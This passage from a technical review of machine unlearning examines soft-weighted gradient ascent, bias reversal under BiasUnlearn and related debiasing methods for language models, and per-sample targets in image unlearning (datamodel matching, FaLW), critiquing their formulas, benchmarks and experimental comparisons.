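Gradient ascent replaces the inverse Hessian with a constant and takes a series of steps. In each step, a sample contributes

change in parameters = −ε_i × step size × g_i

A weight of −1 gives +step size × g_i, which is ordinary ascent. In the example, A gets ascent at 75% strength and C at 15%. E gets descent at 30% strength, so the model trains on it a little more. The preprint's appendix mistakenly gives this formula with a plus sign, which would train the model harder on A and raise the loss on E, widening the gap.

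Weighted ascent should at least start in the right direction. When the weights are proportional to a_i, the sum of ε_i g_i is proportional to

(1/n) Σ g_i g_iᵀ × H⁻¹ × gradient of the gap

In a logistic regression whose predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, the average of g_i g_iᵀ is close to H. The two then cancel, so the weighted update is close to ordinary gradient descent on the gap, although it uses only the losses of training samples.

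The limit on the total correction applies less well to gradient ascent because it was calculated for one update with the inverse Hessian, whereas the total effect of ascent depends on the step size and the number of steps. With the same weights, doubling the number of steps early in ascent roughly doubles the correction. The weights also stay fixed when the gap crosses zero, so ascent can still overshoot. The published algorithm checks before the update whether the model needs correcting, but does not measure the gap again during it.

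Fractional weights also don't give a sample a stopping point. With a weight of −0.15, the first section's sample with a starting probability of 0.55 needs about 2.8 units of ascent to flip instead of 0.4, but it still flips if the run is long enough. To get the protection that the limit is meant to provide, a user would have to measure the signed gap after every pass and stop when it reaches zero.

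### Tests against hard weighting

Qiao and colleagues tested nine unlearning algorithms with hard and soft weights, using at most 30 passes through the data. Gradient ascent, influence functions and SCRUB are already familiar. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the retain set. The experiments combine it with gradient ascent, so the results show eight methods. Fisher forgetting and NTK forgetting use other approximations of the loss's curvature. Bad-T trains the model to imitate the original model on retained samples and a randomly initialised one on forget samples. CF-k fine-tunes only the last k layers of a network, and EU-k retrains those layers from scratch. In the soft versions, the weights multiply each sample's contribution to the update or the objective.

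Besides Adult and CelebA, Qiao and colleagues used three data sets: Bank, which records whether a bank's clients took up a subscription; Jigsaw, online comments labelled for toxicity; and CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes. Their models were logistic regression, a small neural network and two larger image classifiers, ResNet-18 on CelebA for fairness and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for robustness. For the neural networks, they estimated influence and updated parameters only in the last layer.

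The preprint presents the results as plots. In the conference version, Qiao and colleagues also give the percentage by which soft weights improved on hard ones, averaged over five random seeds. In the results for gradient ascent with fine-tuning and for influence functions, the first figure in each cell is the improvement in demographic parity and the second the improvement in test accuracy:

| | Adult | Bank | CelebA | Jigsaw |
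|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, logistic regression | 25.0% / 3.5% | 98.9% / 2.3% | 40.2% / 4.4% | 23.5% / 7.4% |
| Gradient ascent, small network | 0.0% / 5.5% | 70.6% / 3.6% | 14.3% / 5.0% | 28.6% / 6.0% |
| Influence functions, logistic regression | 28.6% / 5.6% | 97.2% / 2.9% | 79.3% / 7.0% | 10.6% / 8.1% |
| Influence functions, small network | 54.7% / 4.7% | 98.1% / 2.4% | 50.0% / 7.7% | 48.7% / 2.3% |

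Across all algorithms and both models, soft weights improved fairness in 46 of 52 comparisons, left it unchanged in four and reduced it slightly in two. The reductions were 3.4% for Fisher forgetting on Adult and 0.7% for Bad-T on Jigsaw, and Qiao and colleagues attribute them to the limited budget. Robustness improved in every comparison, by 0.5% to 15.9%, and accuracy was always higher than with hard weights.

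The largest percentage improvements are for small gaps. The plotted gaps for logistic regression reach only about 0.03 on Bank, compared with about 0.20 on Adult, so a 98.9% improvement on Bank reduces the gap by at most about 0.03. The percentages, like the plots, use absolute gaps, so they cannot confirm that the limit prevented reversals.

The comparison also changes several things at once. Soft weighting uses the whole training set, gives extra weight to helpful samples, limits the total correction and protects the validation loss. Hard weighting as tested here does none of these. The gains in accuracy could, for example, come mainly from the utility condition rather than from how the method treats borderline samples. A fairer test of unequal weights would compare them with equal fractional weights under the same limit and utility condition.

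Compared with the original model, the results are weaker. In most of the plots, some soft-weighted algorithms improved both the target metric and accuracy, which Qiao and colleagues call a "free lunch". The effect was strongest for logistic regression on Adult and Bank, where they used only 1,000 training samples. The exceptions were logistic regression on CelebA and Jigsaw in the fairness task, with 62,497 and 18,000 training samples. Qiao and colleagues explain that errors in the influence estimates accumulate as the data set grows, which can slightly reduce accuracy despite the utility condition. This can only be part of the reason, because both measures improved on the same two data sets with the small network, and also with logistic regression when the target was robustness.

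On the two ResNets, the preprint describes soft weighting as "competitive or superior", so the advantage is less uniform there.

Computing the weights takes about 0.03% of the total time for the influence-function method. The total includes the influence estimates, which hard weighting also needs if the harmful samples are not known in advance. Qiao and colleagues add that soft weighting needs no search for the right number of samples to remove. This holds for the single update with the inverse Hessian, but with gradient ascent the user still has to choose a step size and a stopping point.

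### Dependence on convexity and validation data

Influence functions assume a strictly convex loss, but the loss of a deep network is not convex. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that influence estimates for deep networks can be fragile, depend on the numerical method used to apply the inverse Hessian, and approximate something other than the retrained model. Wu and colleagues also tested altering training images along directions derived from influence estimates. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this failed as a deletion method in all three runs. The result is only indirect evidence about soft weighting, which changes the weights of samples, not the images.

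Qiao and colleagues reply that their calculations cover only the last layer, where the loss is convex. They cite earlier work in which retraining only the last layer matched the best methods for making a classifier reliable across groups, and conclude that their approach extends to any neural network. But the estimates then predict the effect of retraining the last layer on features that the earlier layers had already learned from all the data. If those layers have discarded the information needed to treat two groups alike, weighting samples in the last layer cannot recover it.

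An experiment with another influence-based method supports part of their reply. In *IMU*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared influence estimates from the last layer with estimates from the full network. The two ranked samples almost identically, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.992, and the last-layer version was eight times as fast. But since both are estimates, their high correlation does not show that either predicts the effect of retraining.

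The method also depends on a validation set with group labels, because both the gap and each sample's effect on it are measured there. A correction that brings the validation gap to zero can leave a small gap in either direction on new data. The Adult validation set has 7,530 records, about a third of them from women. If predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.007. That is small compared with a gap of 0.20 but nearly a quarter of a gap of 0.03, so validation sets of this size may be too small to guarantee the right sign when the original gap is as small as Bank's.

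### Why fractional weights do not suit erasure requests

Soft weighting does not aim to remove all of a record's influence, which is what a person who asks a company to delete their record wants. In the five-sample example, A keeps a quarter of its original weight, and when A is useful for prediction it keeps all of it. Even a weight of exactly −1 would remove A only from the last layer of a network, while the earlier layers would still reflect it. Qiao and colleagues accept this, describing unlearning in their work as a means of improving fairness and robustness, not an end in itself. They argue that tests of whether a sample has been forgotten are not enough to judge it.

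Other researchers have nevertheless applied unequal weights to deletion. In *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, He, Yang and Chang (2025) base the weights on data value, which is how much a sample contributes to the model's performance. If a user asks for a record's deletion and the record harms performance, it gets a weight of 1 and the update removes it in full. If it has no effect on performance, its weight is 0, and the company deletes the record without updating the model. A useful record with value q gets

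weight = α × (smallest positive value in the data) / q

where α is at most 1, and 0.5 in their experiments. The more the model benefits from a record, the less of its influence the update removes.

This seems to defeat the purpose of a deletion request, but He and colleagues add enough random noise to the model before release to satisfy the probabilistic definition of unlearning from the first section. They also retrain the model if the loss gradient on the remaining data is not below a threshold after an update. Their bound on the distance from the retrained model holds for any weights between 0 and 1, even if every weight is 0. In that case the model does not change, and the noise provides all of the protection. The version without noise, which they suggest keeping for predictions, may still carry much of a valuable record's influence.

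He and colleagues also tried their weights in gradient ascent, on handwritten digits and on film reviews labelled by sentiment. As deletions accumulated, accuracy kept falling under ordinary ascent but remained stable under the weighted version, where it was sometimes slightly higher than after retraining. Higher accuracy than the retrained model may mean that the model still benefits from records it should have forgotten, so it is not evidence of better deletion. The guarantee does not cover this version, because the proofs apply to convex models updated with the inverse Hessian.

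Fan and colleagues' IMU assigns weights in nearly the opposite way. It estimates how much each forget sample helps the model fit the forget set, applies the strongest ascent to the samples that help most, and skips those that do not help. In experiments that each removed one CIFAR-10 class, ordinary ascent and IMU both reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to below 1%, averaged over the ten classes. Average test accuracy on the other classes was 72.4% after ordinary ascent, 93.4% after IMU and 94.4% after retraining. IMU also limits damage to the other classes by changing only the last layer, so this comparison alone does not show how much of the gain came from the sample weights. *Machine Unlearning via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting and Multi-stage Objective Optimization* (2026) also criticises weighting samples equally in deletion, because doing so does not account for the unclear boundaries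 between similar classes.

### No tests on language models

Gradient ascent is a common unlearning method for language models, but Qiao and colleagues did not test soft weighting on these models, citing limited resources and the lack of established benchmarks for fairness and robustness in language-model unlearning. He and colleagues also did not test their method on large language models, noting that computing gradients, curvature and data values for billions of parameters would take a great deal of memory and time. Fan and colleagues did apply IMU to Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, but for deletion rather than bias correction.

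The preprint says that updating only a convex last layer may work less well for models that generate text or images, and it recommends replacing the inverse Hessian with a constant. For a language model, soft weighting would therefore become weighted gradient ascent, and the limit Δ would no longer determine the size of the correction.

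## Language models whose stereotypes reverse during unlearning

Bias reversal is easier to detect in language models than in the classifiers above, because stereotype benchmarks measure the direction of a model's bias as well as its size. Several debiasing methods have pushed models past neutral on these benchmarks. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) introduces BiasUnlearn, a method designed to prevent this.

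Earlier attempts reduced stereotyping without reversing it. *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods on three OPT models and LLaMA-2 7B. One lowered the probability of stereotyped answers by changing only the weights that seemed most closely tied to bias. The other fine-tuned a copy of the model on biased text and subtracted 60% of the resulting weight change from the original weights. On a scale where 50 is neutral, the models scored between 65.6 and 68.1 before unlearning and between 56.5 and 63.6 afterward.

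### The StereoSet score

StereoSet is a collection of test items about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and an unrelated option. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one item, "Afghanistan is a ___ country", in which the stereotype is "dangerous", the anti-stereotype is "important" and the unrelated word is "frame".

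The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. At 50 it prefers each equally often, and below 50 the bias has reversed. A separate language-modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one. A third score combines them:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

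With equal language-modelling scores, models at 45 and 55 get the same ICAT, so the combined score hides the direction of the bias.

A score of 50 is also a weaker condition than Liu and colleagues' own definition of an unbiased model, which requires a neutral word to be equally likely in contexts that differ only in the group they mention. Testing that would require comparing the probability of "dangerous" for Afghanistan with its probability for another country, but StereoSet keeps the country fixed and changes the adjective.

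### Why the score can fall below 50

BiasUnlearn leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones to minimise

0.4 × forgetting loss + 0.4 × retention loss + 0.2 × KL term

The forgetting loss lowers the probability of stereotypes using negative preference optimisation (NPO), a variant of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as a sample's probability falls. The retention loss is the ordinary training loss on anti-stereotypes. The KL term penalises changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text.

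For one pair of sentences, let

d = log p(stereotype) − log p(anti-stereotype)

The model prefers the stereotype when d is positive and is neutral when d is zero. Forgetting lowers the probability of the stereotype and retention raises that of the anti-stereotype, so both lower d. Neither loss depends on whether d has reached zero, so the retention loss keeps raising the probability of the anti-stereotype even when the model already prefers it.

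GPT2-medium's stereotype score before unlearning was 62.74, so it already preferred the anti-stereotype on about 37% of the test items. If the training items are similar, the model also already prefers the anti-stereotype in more than a third of the pairs whose stereotypes are in the forget set, and unlearning pushes those pairs further from neutral.

### How BiasUnlearn tries to prevent reversal

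One safeguard is to add a small portion of the anti-stereotypes, which differ from the stereotypes only in the critical words, to the forget set. The forgetting loss lowers the probability of these anti-stereotypes while the retention loss raises it, and the conflicting gradients slow the drift towards reversal. The model can still move past neutral, because the remaining pairs continue in the original direction.

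In dynamic dataset swapping, Liu and colleagues check each category's stereotype score during training, using a development set, a small group of items kept out of training. If the score for religion falls below 50, for example, they swap the forget and retain sets for religion. The model then unlearns religious anti-stereotypes and trains on religious stereotypes, which should push the score back up. The other categories continue as before. Unlike plain gradient ascent, this method responds to the direction of the measured bias, but only after a category has reversed.

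Early stopping ends the run when all four categories are within two points of 50 on the development set at the same time. The categories start with different amounts of bias, though, and the model may learn them at different speeds.

The development set has 50 items per category. One changed preference moves a category's score by about two points, and the standard error near 50 is about seven points. A category can therefore meet the stopping rule by chance while its true score is well outside the two-point range. The same noise affects swapping, because even an exactly neutral category will often have a measured score below 50.

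### Results on four models

Liu and colleagues trained on StereoSet's original test set and tested on its original development set, which has 4,232 items. They compared BiasUnlearn with four other methods. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model on anti-stereotypes. Self-Debias uses prompts to bring out a model's biases, then lowers the probability of the words those prompts make more likely. CAFIE evens out the model's predictions across versions of a prompt that mention different groups. BiasEdit trains auxiliary networks to edit selected weights.

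Each cell gives the overall stereotype score, with the change in the language-modelling score in brackets. The language-modelling changes for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B appear to be swapped in the published table. They are swapped back here because they then agree with nearly all the published ICAT scores.

| | GPT2-medium | GPT2-large | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.74 | 64.26 | 65.19 | 67.69 |
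| CDA | 54.27 (+2.98) | 52.58 (+3.55) | 47.56 (+4.32) | 55.18 (+1.69) |
| Self-Debias | 59.25 (−3.27) | 61.08 (−3.27) | 54.49 (−35.82) | 57.45 (−32.97) |
| CAFIE | 60.74 (−3.14) | 61.38 (−3.02) | 63.89 (−5.11) | 64.37 (−5.43) |
| BiasEdit | 53.87 (−2.63) | 54.19 (−3.13) | 45.93 (−26.07) | 45.20 (−13.56) |
| BiasUnlearn | 50.83 (−0.20) | 50.62 (−0.26) | 49.92 (−0.40) | 51.71 (−1.42) |

BiasUnlearn came closest to 50 on every model and changed the language-modelling score least. But six of its 16 category scores were more than two points from 50 on the test data. The furthest was gender on Llama3-8B, at 54.69. The lowest was religion on GPT2-large, at 47.49, but the test set has only 159 religion items, so that result is compatible with no reversal.

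Liu and colleagues also tested the models on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of 1,508 sentence pairs that uses the same kind of score. BiasUnlearn scored between 47.17 and 52.96 for gender, race and religion. However, the researchers used a different saved copy of each model than they had for StereoSet, so the results do not show that any single copy is close to neutral on both benchmarks.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues applied the additional weights trained on a base model to its instruction-tuned version, without feedback to adjust the correction. The overall scores were 53.61 for Mistral and 50.75 for Llama, but the gender score on Mistral fell only from 72.16 to 57.27, while the religion score on Llama fell from 61.24 to 45.98. Liu and colleagues take the overall result as evidence that biases form during pre-training and survive fine-tuning. The category scores suggest that the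 right amount of correction still differs between the two versions of a model.

### Which safeguards the ablations test

Liu and colleagues tested what each component contributes by removing one at a time and comparing the resulting versions of GPT2-large after 1,000 training steps.

| | Stereotype score | Language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 53.73 | 92.95 |
| No anti-stereotypes in the forget set | 44.72 | 86.84 |
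| No KL term | 43.14 | 88.22 |
| No retention loss | 47.56 | 57.72 |

Without the anti-stereotypes in the forget set, the bias reversed. This supports using them to limit overshoot, though the stereotype score fell even further without the KL term, which Liu and colleagues include to protect the model's general abilities. In their text, they instead credit the anti-stereotypes with the larger effect on this score. The KL term may prevent reversal just by keeping the model closer to its original state, which slows every change.

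The version without the retention loss has a fairly neutral stereotype score of 47.56, but it barely prefers meaningful options to unrelated ones. A model choosing at random would score about 50 on both measures. The stereotype score means little once the model has stopped working, as with the CelebA classifier that satisfied demographic parity by guessing.

No ablation isolates swapping or early stopping, the two safeguards that respond to the sign of the bias, so the ablations give no direct evidence that either works. If swapping was active in these runs, it had not brought the two reversed models back to 50 by step 1,000, and if it was switched off, its effect remains untested.

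### A neutral category can hide biased sentences

Swapping and early stopping both act on the score for a whole category. Consider a category with six sentence pairs, and suppose for simplicity that unlearning lowers d by the same amount in each:

| Pair | d at the start | After a fall of 0.75 | After a fall of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.00 | +3.25 | +2.75 |
| B | +2.00 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| C | +1.00 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
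| D | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| E | −1.00 | −1.75 | −2.25 |
| F | −3.00 | −3.75 | −4.25 |
| Stereotype score | 66.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Average distance of d from zero | 1.92 | 1.75 | 1.83 |

After a fall of 0.75, the category's stereotype score is 50, which is exactly neutral, so early stopping would end unlearning there. Yet the model still assigns the stereotype in pair A about 26 times the probability of the anti-stereotype, and the anti-stereotype in pair F about 43 times the probability of the stereotype. The average distance from neutral has fallen by only 9%. The score reached 50 because the anti-stereotype became more likely than the stereotype in pair D, which had been only mildly stereotyped.

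If training continues to a fall of 1.25, pair C also reverses and the score drops to 33.3. Swapping the data sets would then raise d for all six pairs, which would bring C and D back towards neutral but also strengthen the stereotype in A. Moving the whole category up or down cannot correct both A and F.

This is the language-model version of the overshoot that Qiao and colleagues describe, in which equal treatment reverses mild cases before it corrects severe ones. Real updates move pairs by different amounts, so the extent of the problem in BiasUnlearn has to be measured. Liu and colleagues' published results do not show it, because they include scores for whole categories and benchmarks and a few sample answers, but no preferences or probability differences for individual StereoSet sentences.

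*WinoQueer-NL* (2026), which tests Dutch language models for stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, reports a separate score for each identity because strong preferences in opposite directions can average out to an apparently neutral 50. StereoSet's race category covers many nationalities, so its average could similarly hide a remaining stereotype about one nationality and a reversed stereotype about another.

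The data needed to check this are easy to collect. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) describes a tool that reports the log-probability difference for each CrowS-Pairs item as well as the usual count of preferences. Recording the same difference for each StereoSet pair before and after unlearning would show how many mild pairs had reversed and how many strong stereotypes remained.

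Training can also use a target for each pair. The loss in *BiasEdit* measures how far the model's predictions for the stereotype differ from those for the anti-stereotype, in both directions. It is zero when they match and grows as either becomes more likely than the other. Unlike BiasUnlearn's forgetting and retention losses, it does not push the model past neutral on a training pair.

BiasEdit trains towards a neutral target, but in Liu and colleagues' tests it took the stereotype scores of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B below 50. On Llama3-8B, the score for profession fell from 68.40 to 40.32. One possible reason is that a neutral target on the training pairs does not guarantee neutrality on new ones. Another is that both models lost much of their language-modelling ability. The stereotype score may also exaggerate the reversal, because it counts a slight preference for the anti-stereotype the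 same as a strong one.

### Reversal without gradient ascent

BiasEdit and CDA do not use gradient ascent, so the comparison shows that other methods can also reverse a bias. Liu and colleagues found the same risk with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. On Llama3-8B, the stereotype score kept falling as DPO training continued, and stopping near 50 required careful tuning. Getting the score below 50 was difficult with ordinary fine-tuning on equal numbers of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes.

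*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller reversal with HEIMAT, a method that moved TinyBERT's overall CrowS-Pairs score from 58.16 to 46.22. The new overall score is closer to 50, which the paper treats as an improvement, but the model's preference on some pairs must have changed from stereotypical to anti-stereotypical.

The largest reversal comes from Dang and colleagues' experiments on unlearning hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge, rather than stereotypes. They used representation misdirection, which trains a model to move its internal representations of the forget texts towards a chosen target, usually a random direction. Dang and colleagues instead used StereoSet to find a direction that separates stereotypes from anti-stereotypes, and pushed the representations towards the anti-stereotypical side.

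They then gave the models StereoSet items as multiple-choice questions and recorded which of the three answers each model assigned the highest probability. For Mistral-7B, the last column gives the stereotype's share of the two meaningful answers, calculated from the rates. This share has a similar meaning to a stereotype score, although the test format differs from Liu and colleagues'.

| Mistral-7B | Stereotype | Anti-stereotype | Unrelated | Stereotype share |
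|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.8% | 31.4% | 7.8% | 65.9% |
| Random direction | 46.8% | 46.3% | 6.9% | 50.3% |
| Anti-stereotype direction | 36.6% | 53.5% | 9.9% | 40.6% |

The random direction alone brought the model almost exactly to neutral. It accounts for 14.0 of the 24.2 points by which the stereotype rate fell. Steering towards anti-stereotypes explains only the rest, but that was enough to take the model well past neutral. Zephyr-7B changed much less under the same treatment. Its stereotype rate fell from 52.7% to 47.7% but remained higher than its anti-stereotype rate, which rose from 35.8% to 40.2%.

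Dang and colleagues describe both results as reductions in bias because they count a lower stereotype rate and a higher anti-stereotype rate as improvements. A model that always chose the anti-stereotype would be ideal by that standard, but under StereoSet's scoring it would be as biased as one that always chose the stereotype.

### A reproduction on newer models

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reproduced BiasUnlearn as a baseline in *MASCRDM*, a paper about a system of AI agents that monitors language-model training for bias. They gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B ordinary instruction training, then trained each model with BiasUnlearn on StereoSet, using both dataset swapping and a forget set that included anti-stereotypes.

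BiasUnlearn made only a small correction on CrowS-Pairs. Qwen3-8B scored 61.74 afterward, compared with 64.46 for the baseline model, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.59, compared with 65.38. These scores were the closest to 50 among the four debiasing methods tested. Even these differences may overstate the effect, because Zhang and colleagues describe their baseline as a model fine-tuned on data that included StereoSet's stereotypes, whereas the BiasUnlearn models' initial instruction training did not include them.

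Several differences could explain why Liu and colleagues got much closer to neutral. Liu and colleagues chose a separate saved copy of each model for CrowS-Pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues trained on all 2,123 StereoSet items and kept none for validation, so the swapping rule could not measure bias on held-out StereoSet items. If it used training items instead, their score may have reached 50 while the model still preferred stereotypes in new sentences, and the swap would then have come too early. Zhang and colleagues give no StereoSet scores for the finished models, so it is unclear whether BiasUnlearn reached neutral on the benchmark it was trained on.

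They also used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some contexts don't give enough information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". Others make the answer clear. After BiasUnlearn, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 41.54% to 56.55% on the unclear contexts but fell from 52.62% to 41.31% on the clear ones. This suggests that the model became more likely to answer "unknown" whether or not the context gave the answer. Its bias scores on BBQ, where a negative value would mean an anti-stereotypical preference, moved closer to zero but stayed positive.

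## Image classifiers: a separate target for each forgotten image

BiasEdit can use the same neutral target for every sentence pair, but in deletion each forget sample has its own target, which is the loss a retrained model would have on it. Nobody knows these losses without retraining. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*, later published as *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*. They predict the retrained model's output for each image and train the model towards it. *FaLW* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needs less computation. It keeps an existing forget loss and adjusts each image's weight according to how far the image seems to be from its target.

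### Why no single stopping time works

Knowing every image's target loss would not be enough to choose a good stopping time for gradient ascent, because the losses start at different distances from their targets and change at different speeds. The loss curves below are invented to illustrate this. A retrained model would give the true classes of images A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10, so their target losses are about 0.1, 0.7 and 2.3.

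| Passes of ascent | A (target 0.1) | B (target 0.7) | C (target 2.3) | Average (target 1.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 2.93 |

A reaches its target after one pass, B after two and C after four. After three passes, the average loss matches the average target. A rule based on averages would stop there, even though none of the three images is at its target. A's probability is 0.25 instead of 0.90, and C's is 0.55 instead of 0.10. One more pass brings C to its target but leaves A at 0.03 and B at 0.05.

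Real images behave similarly. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that models forget different samples at different rates. Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual CIFAR-10 images while SCRUB was unlearning them. For each image, they fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of retrained models and calculated the likelihood of the unlearned models' average output under that distribution. For many forget images, this likelihood rose and then fell during the run. In *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), gradient ascent needed a well-chosen learning rate and stopping time even for a forget set of ten random images.

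The loss on some forget images should hardly rise at all, as with the ordinary cat photograph in the first section. In a plain-language account of the work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues add that a retrained model may do worse on some retained images if the forget set contained similar images. Raising every forget loss and holding down every retain loss can therefore move some samples in the wrong direction from the start.

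### Predicting the retrained model's output

Georgiev and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which the user can look up the retrained model's outputs but not its parameters. The user could then fine-tune the original model to minimise

Σ (current output − retrained model's output)²

The outputs are the model's logits, and the sum covers the forget set and a random sample of the retain set. Unlike gradient ascent, this method, called oracle matching, has a stopping point. The gradient for each output is proportional to its distance from the target, so it shrinks as the output approaches the target and reverses if the output overshoots.

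To make the method practical, they replace the retrained model's outputs with predictions from data attribution, which estimates how a model's outputs depend on its training data. They train many models on random halves of the training set and record each model's output for an image x. A linear regression then estimates a coefficient β_i(x) for every training image i, which is the amount that including image i adds to the output for x. Subtracting the contributions of the forget set gives the target:

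target for x = original model's output for x − Σ β_i(x)

Suppose the original model gives a photograph of a dog a score of 5.0 for "dog". Training on the photograph contributed 1.5, three similar dogs in the forget set contributed 0.5 each, and a misleading cat in the forget set contributed −0.3. The target is 5.0 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.3 = 2.3. If the user were deleting only this photograph, the target would be 3.5.

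An image's target therefore depends on what else is in the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues tested whether they could ignore this and subtract only each image's own contribution, which corresponds to the memorization score from the first section. For random forget sets, this shortcut worked as well as the full sum because the images are mostly unrelated. For sets of similar images it was less accurate, especially on the images it predicted worst, and rescaling the scores did not make it as accurate as the full sum.

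The complete method, datamodel matching, calculates these targets once and then fine-tunes the model towards them. A company could skip the fine-tuning and subtract the contributions each time it used the model. But it would have to keep the original model, which still contains the deleted data, and estimate new coefficients for every new input.

### Results against gradient ascent

The experiments used a ResNet-9 classifier on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on Living-17, a set of ImageNet photographs of living things in 17 broad classes. Three of the nine CIFAR-10 forget sets were random and held 10, 100 or 500 images. The other six held 10 to 500 images in coherent groups, such as dogs facing the same way. Living-17 had one random forget set of 500 images and two sets of 200, each from a single subgroup of a class.

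Georgiev and colleagues introduced KLoM, the KL divergence of margins, to measure how much unlearned models differ from retrained ones. An image's margin is how strongly a model favours the correct class over the others. For each image, they collected the margins from 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones, put each group into a 20-bin histogram and calculated how much the two histograms differed. A score of zero means the histograms match, and the handling of empty bins caps the score at about 12. The main results give the 95th percentile over images, so a method does well only if it matches retraining on nearly all of them.

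The researchers clipped margins to between −100 and 100 before sorting them into bins. If the bins covered that whole range, each would be 10 units wide, which is too wide to separate a probability of 0.55 from one of 0.99. The bins presumably cover a narrower range for each image.

KLoM also detects damage that a membership inference attack can miss. If a model gives the same output for every image, the attack can't identify which images the model has forgotten. In one test, gradient ascent made the attack barely better than guessing, but only by reducing validation accuracy by 20%.

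Oracle matching, which uses the retrained model's true outputs, came close to that model's behavior on the forget, retain and validation sets with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Retraining from scratch took more than 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. Datamodel matching, which uses predicted outputs instead, did nearly as well as oracle matching and outperformed gradient ascent, gradient descent on the retain set, and SCRUB. These older methods often produced models that were further from the retrained model overall than the original model was.

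The KLoM scores appear only as plots, but Georgiev and colleagues also list each model's accuracy. For every method they chose the settings with the best KLoM score on the hardest forget images. Five of the nine CIFAR-10 forget sets show the range:

| Forget set | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Datamodel matching | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random images | 88.25% | 87.55% | 89.61% | 88.25% |
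| 100 similar images, first group | 88.07% | 81.99% | 89.86% | 88.51% |
| 100 similar images, second group | 88.30% | 81.62% | 89.93% | 88.43% |
| 500 images from two opposite groups | 84.20% | 85.65% | 89.47% | 88.42% |
| 500 images from two other opposite groups | 10.92% | 85.36% | 89.89% | 88.46% |

In the last row, gradient ascent left a classifier that was barely better than guessing among ten classes. Other settings may have done less damage, because the settings were chosen without considering accuracy. The gradient ascent baseline also had no retain term, which favours datamodel matching. SCRUB has one, so it is the fairer comparison.

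Datamodel matching was 0.9 to 1.5 points more accurate than retraining on every CIFAR-10 forget set, so it did not reproduce the retrained model exactly. Its largest errors were on the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reverses some of the original overfitting there.

In a test of the claim about stopping times, images still reached their targets at different speeds under oracle matching, but they rarely moved away again, so the user could keep training until the slower ones reached theirs. Oracle matching also worked over a much wider range of learning rates than SCRUB, whose usable range was less than a factor of ten.

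### What the predictions cost

The 5% figure excludes the compute for attribution, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time computation. Their main results used 20,000 models, each trained on half of the data. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, that equals 10,000 full training runs. The method saves slightly less than one full run per deletion request, so it would reduce total compute only after more than 10,000 requests.

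They found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, which lowers the break-even point to a little over 500 requests. TRAK, a faster attribution method based on influence functions, needed about a thousandth of the main version's computation, or roughly ten training runs. Its predictions were less accurate, but datamodel matching with TRAK still outperformed the older methods.

These break-even points hold only if the same coefficients remain valid for every request. Georgiev and colleagues tested only single requests, and they expect that the coefficients may need recalibrating after many updates. The computation also grows with the number of classes, because each class has its own logit to predict. They think extending the method directly to all of ImageNet or to language models would take too much computation.

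### FaLW: weights that respond to each image

Yu and colleagues do not use attribution. They study forget sets that contain many images from some classes and few from others, as when a customer with narrow tastes closes a shopping account. For each forget image, they compare the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models assign to the true class. If the two differ by more than a small tolerance, they call the result over-forgetting or under-forgetting, their terms for over- and under-unlearning of a single image.

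Since the retrained probability is unknown, they estimate it from images of the same class that the model has never seen. They reason that a properly forgotten image should look to the model like any other unseen image of its class. Before each update, they run the current model on a validation set and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the true-class probabilities in each class. A forget image with current probability p then gets

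z = (p − μ) / σ

weight = 1 + sign(z) × tanh(|z|)^(1/B)

The weight multiplies the image's forget loss and lies between 0 and 2. An image that the model still recognises much better than unseen ones gets nearly double weight, and an image far below the class mean gets almost none. B is a balancing factor that makes the weight more sensitive in classes with few forgotten images:

B = (average number of forget images per class / number in this class)^τ

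Yu and colleagues set τ between 0.1 and 0.2. As an example, take τ = 0.15, a class mean of 0.60, a standard deviation of 0.20 and an average of 150 forget images per class:

| Current probability | z | Weight, class with 150 forget images | Weight, class with 10 | Weight, class with 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
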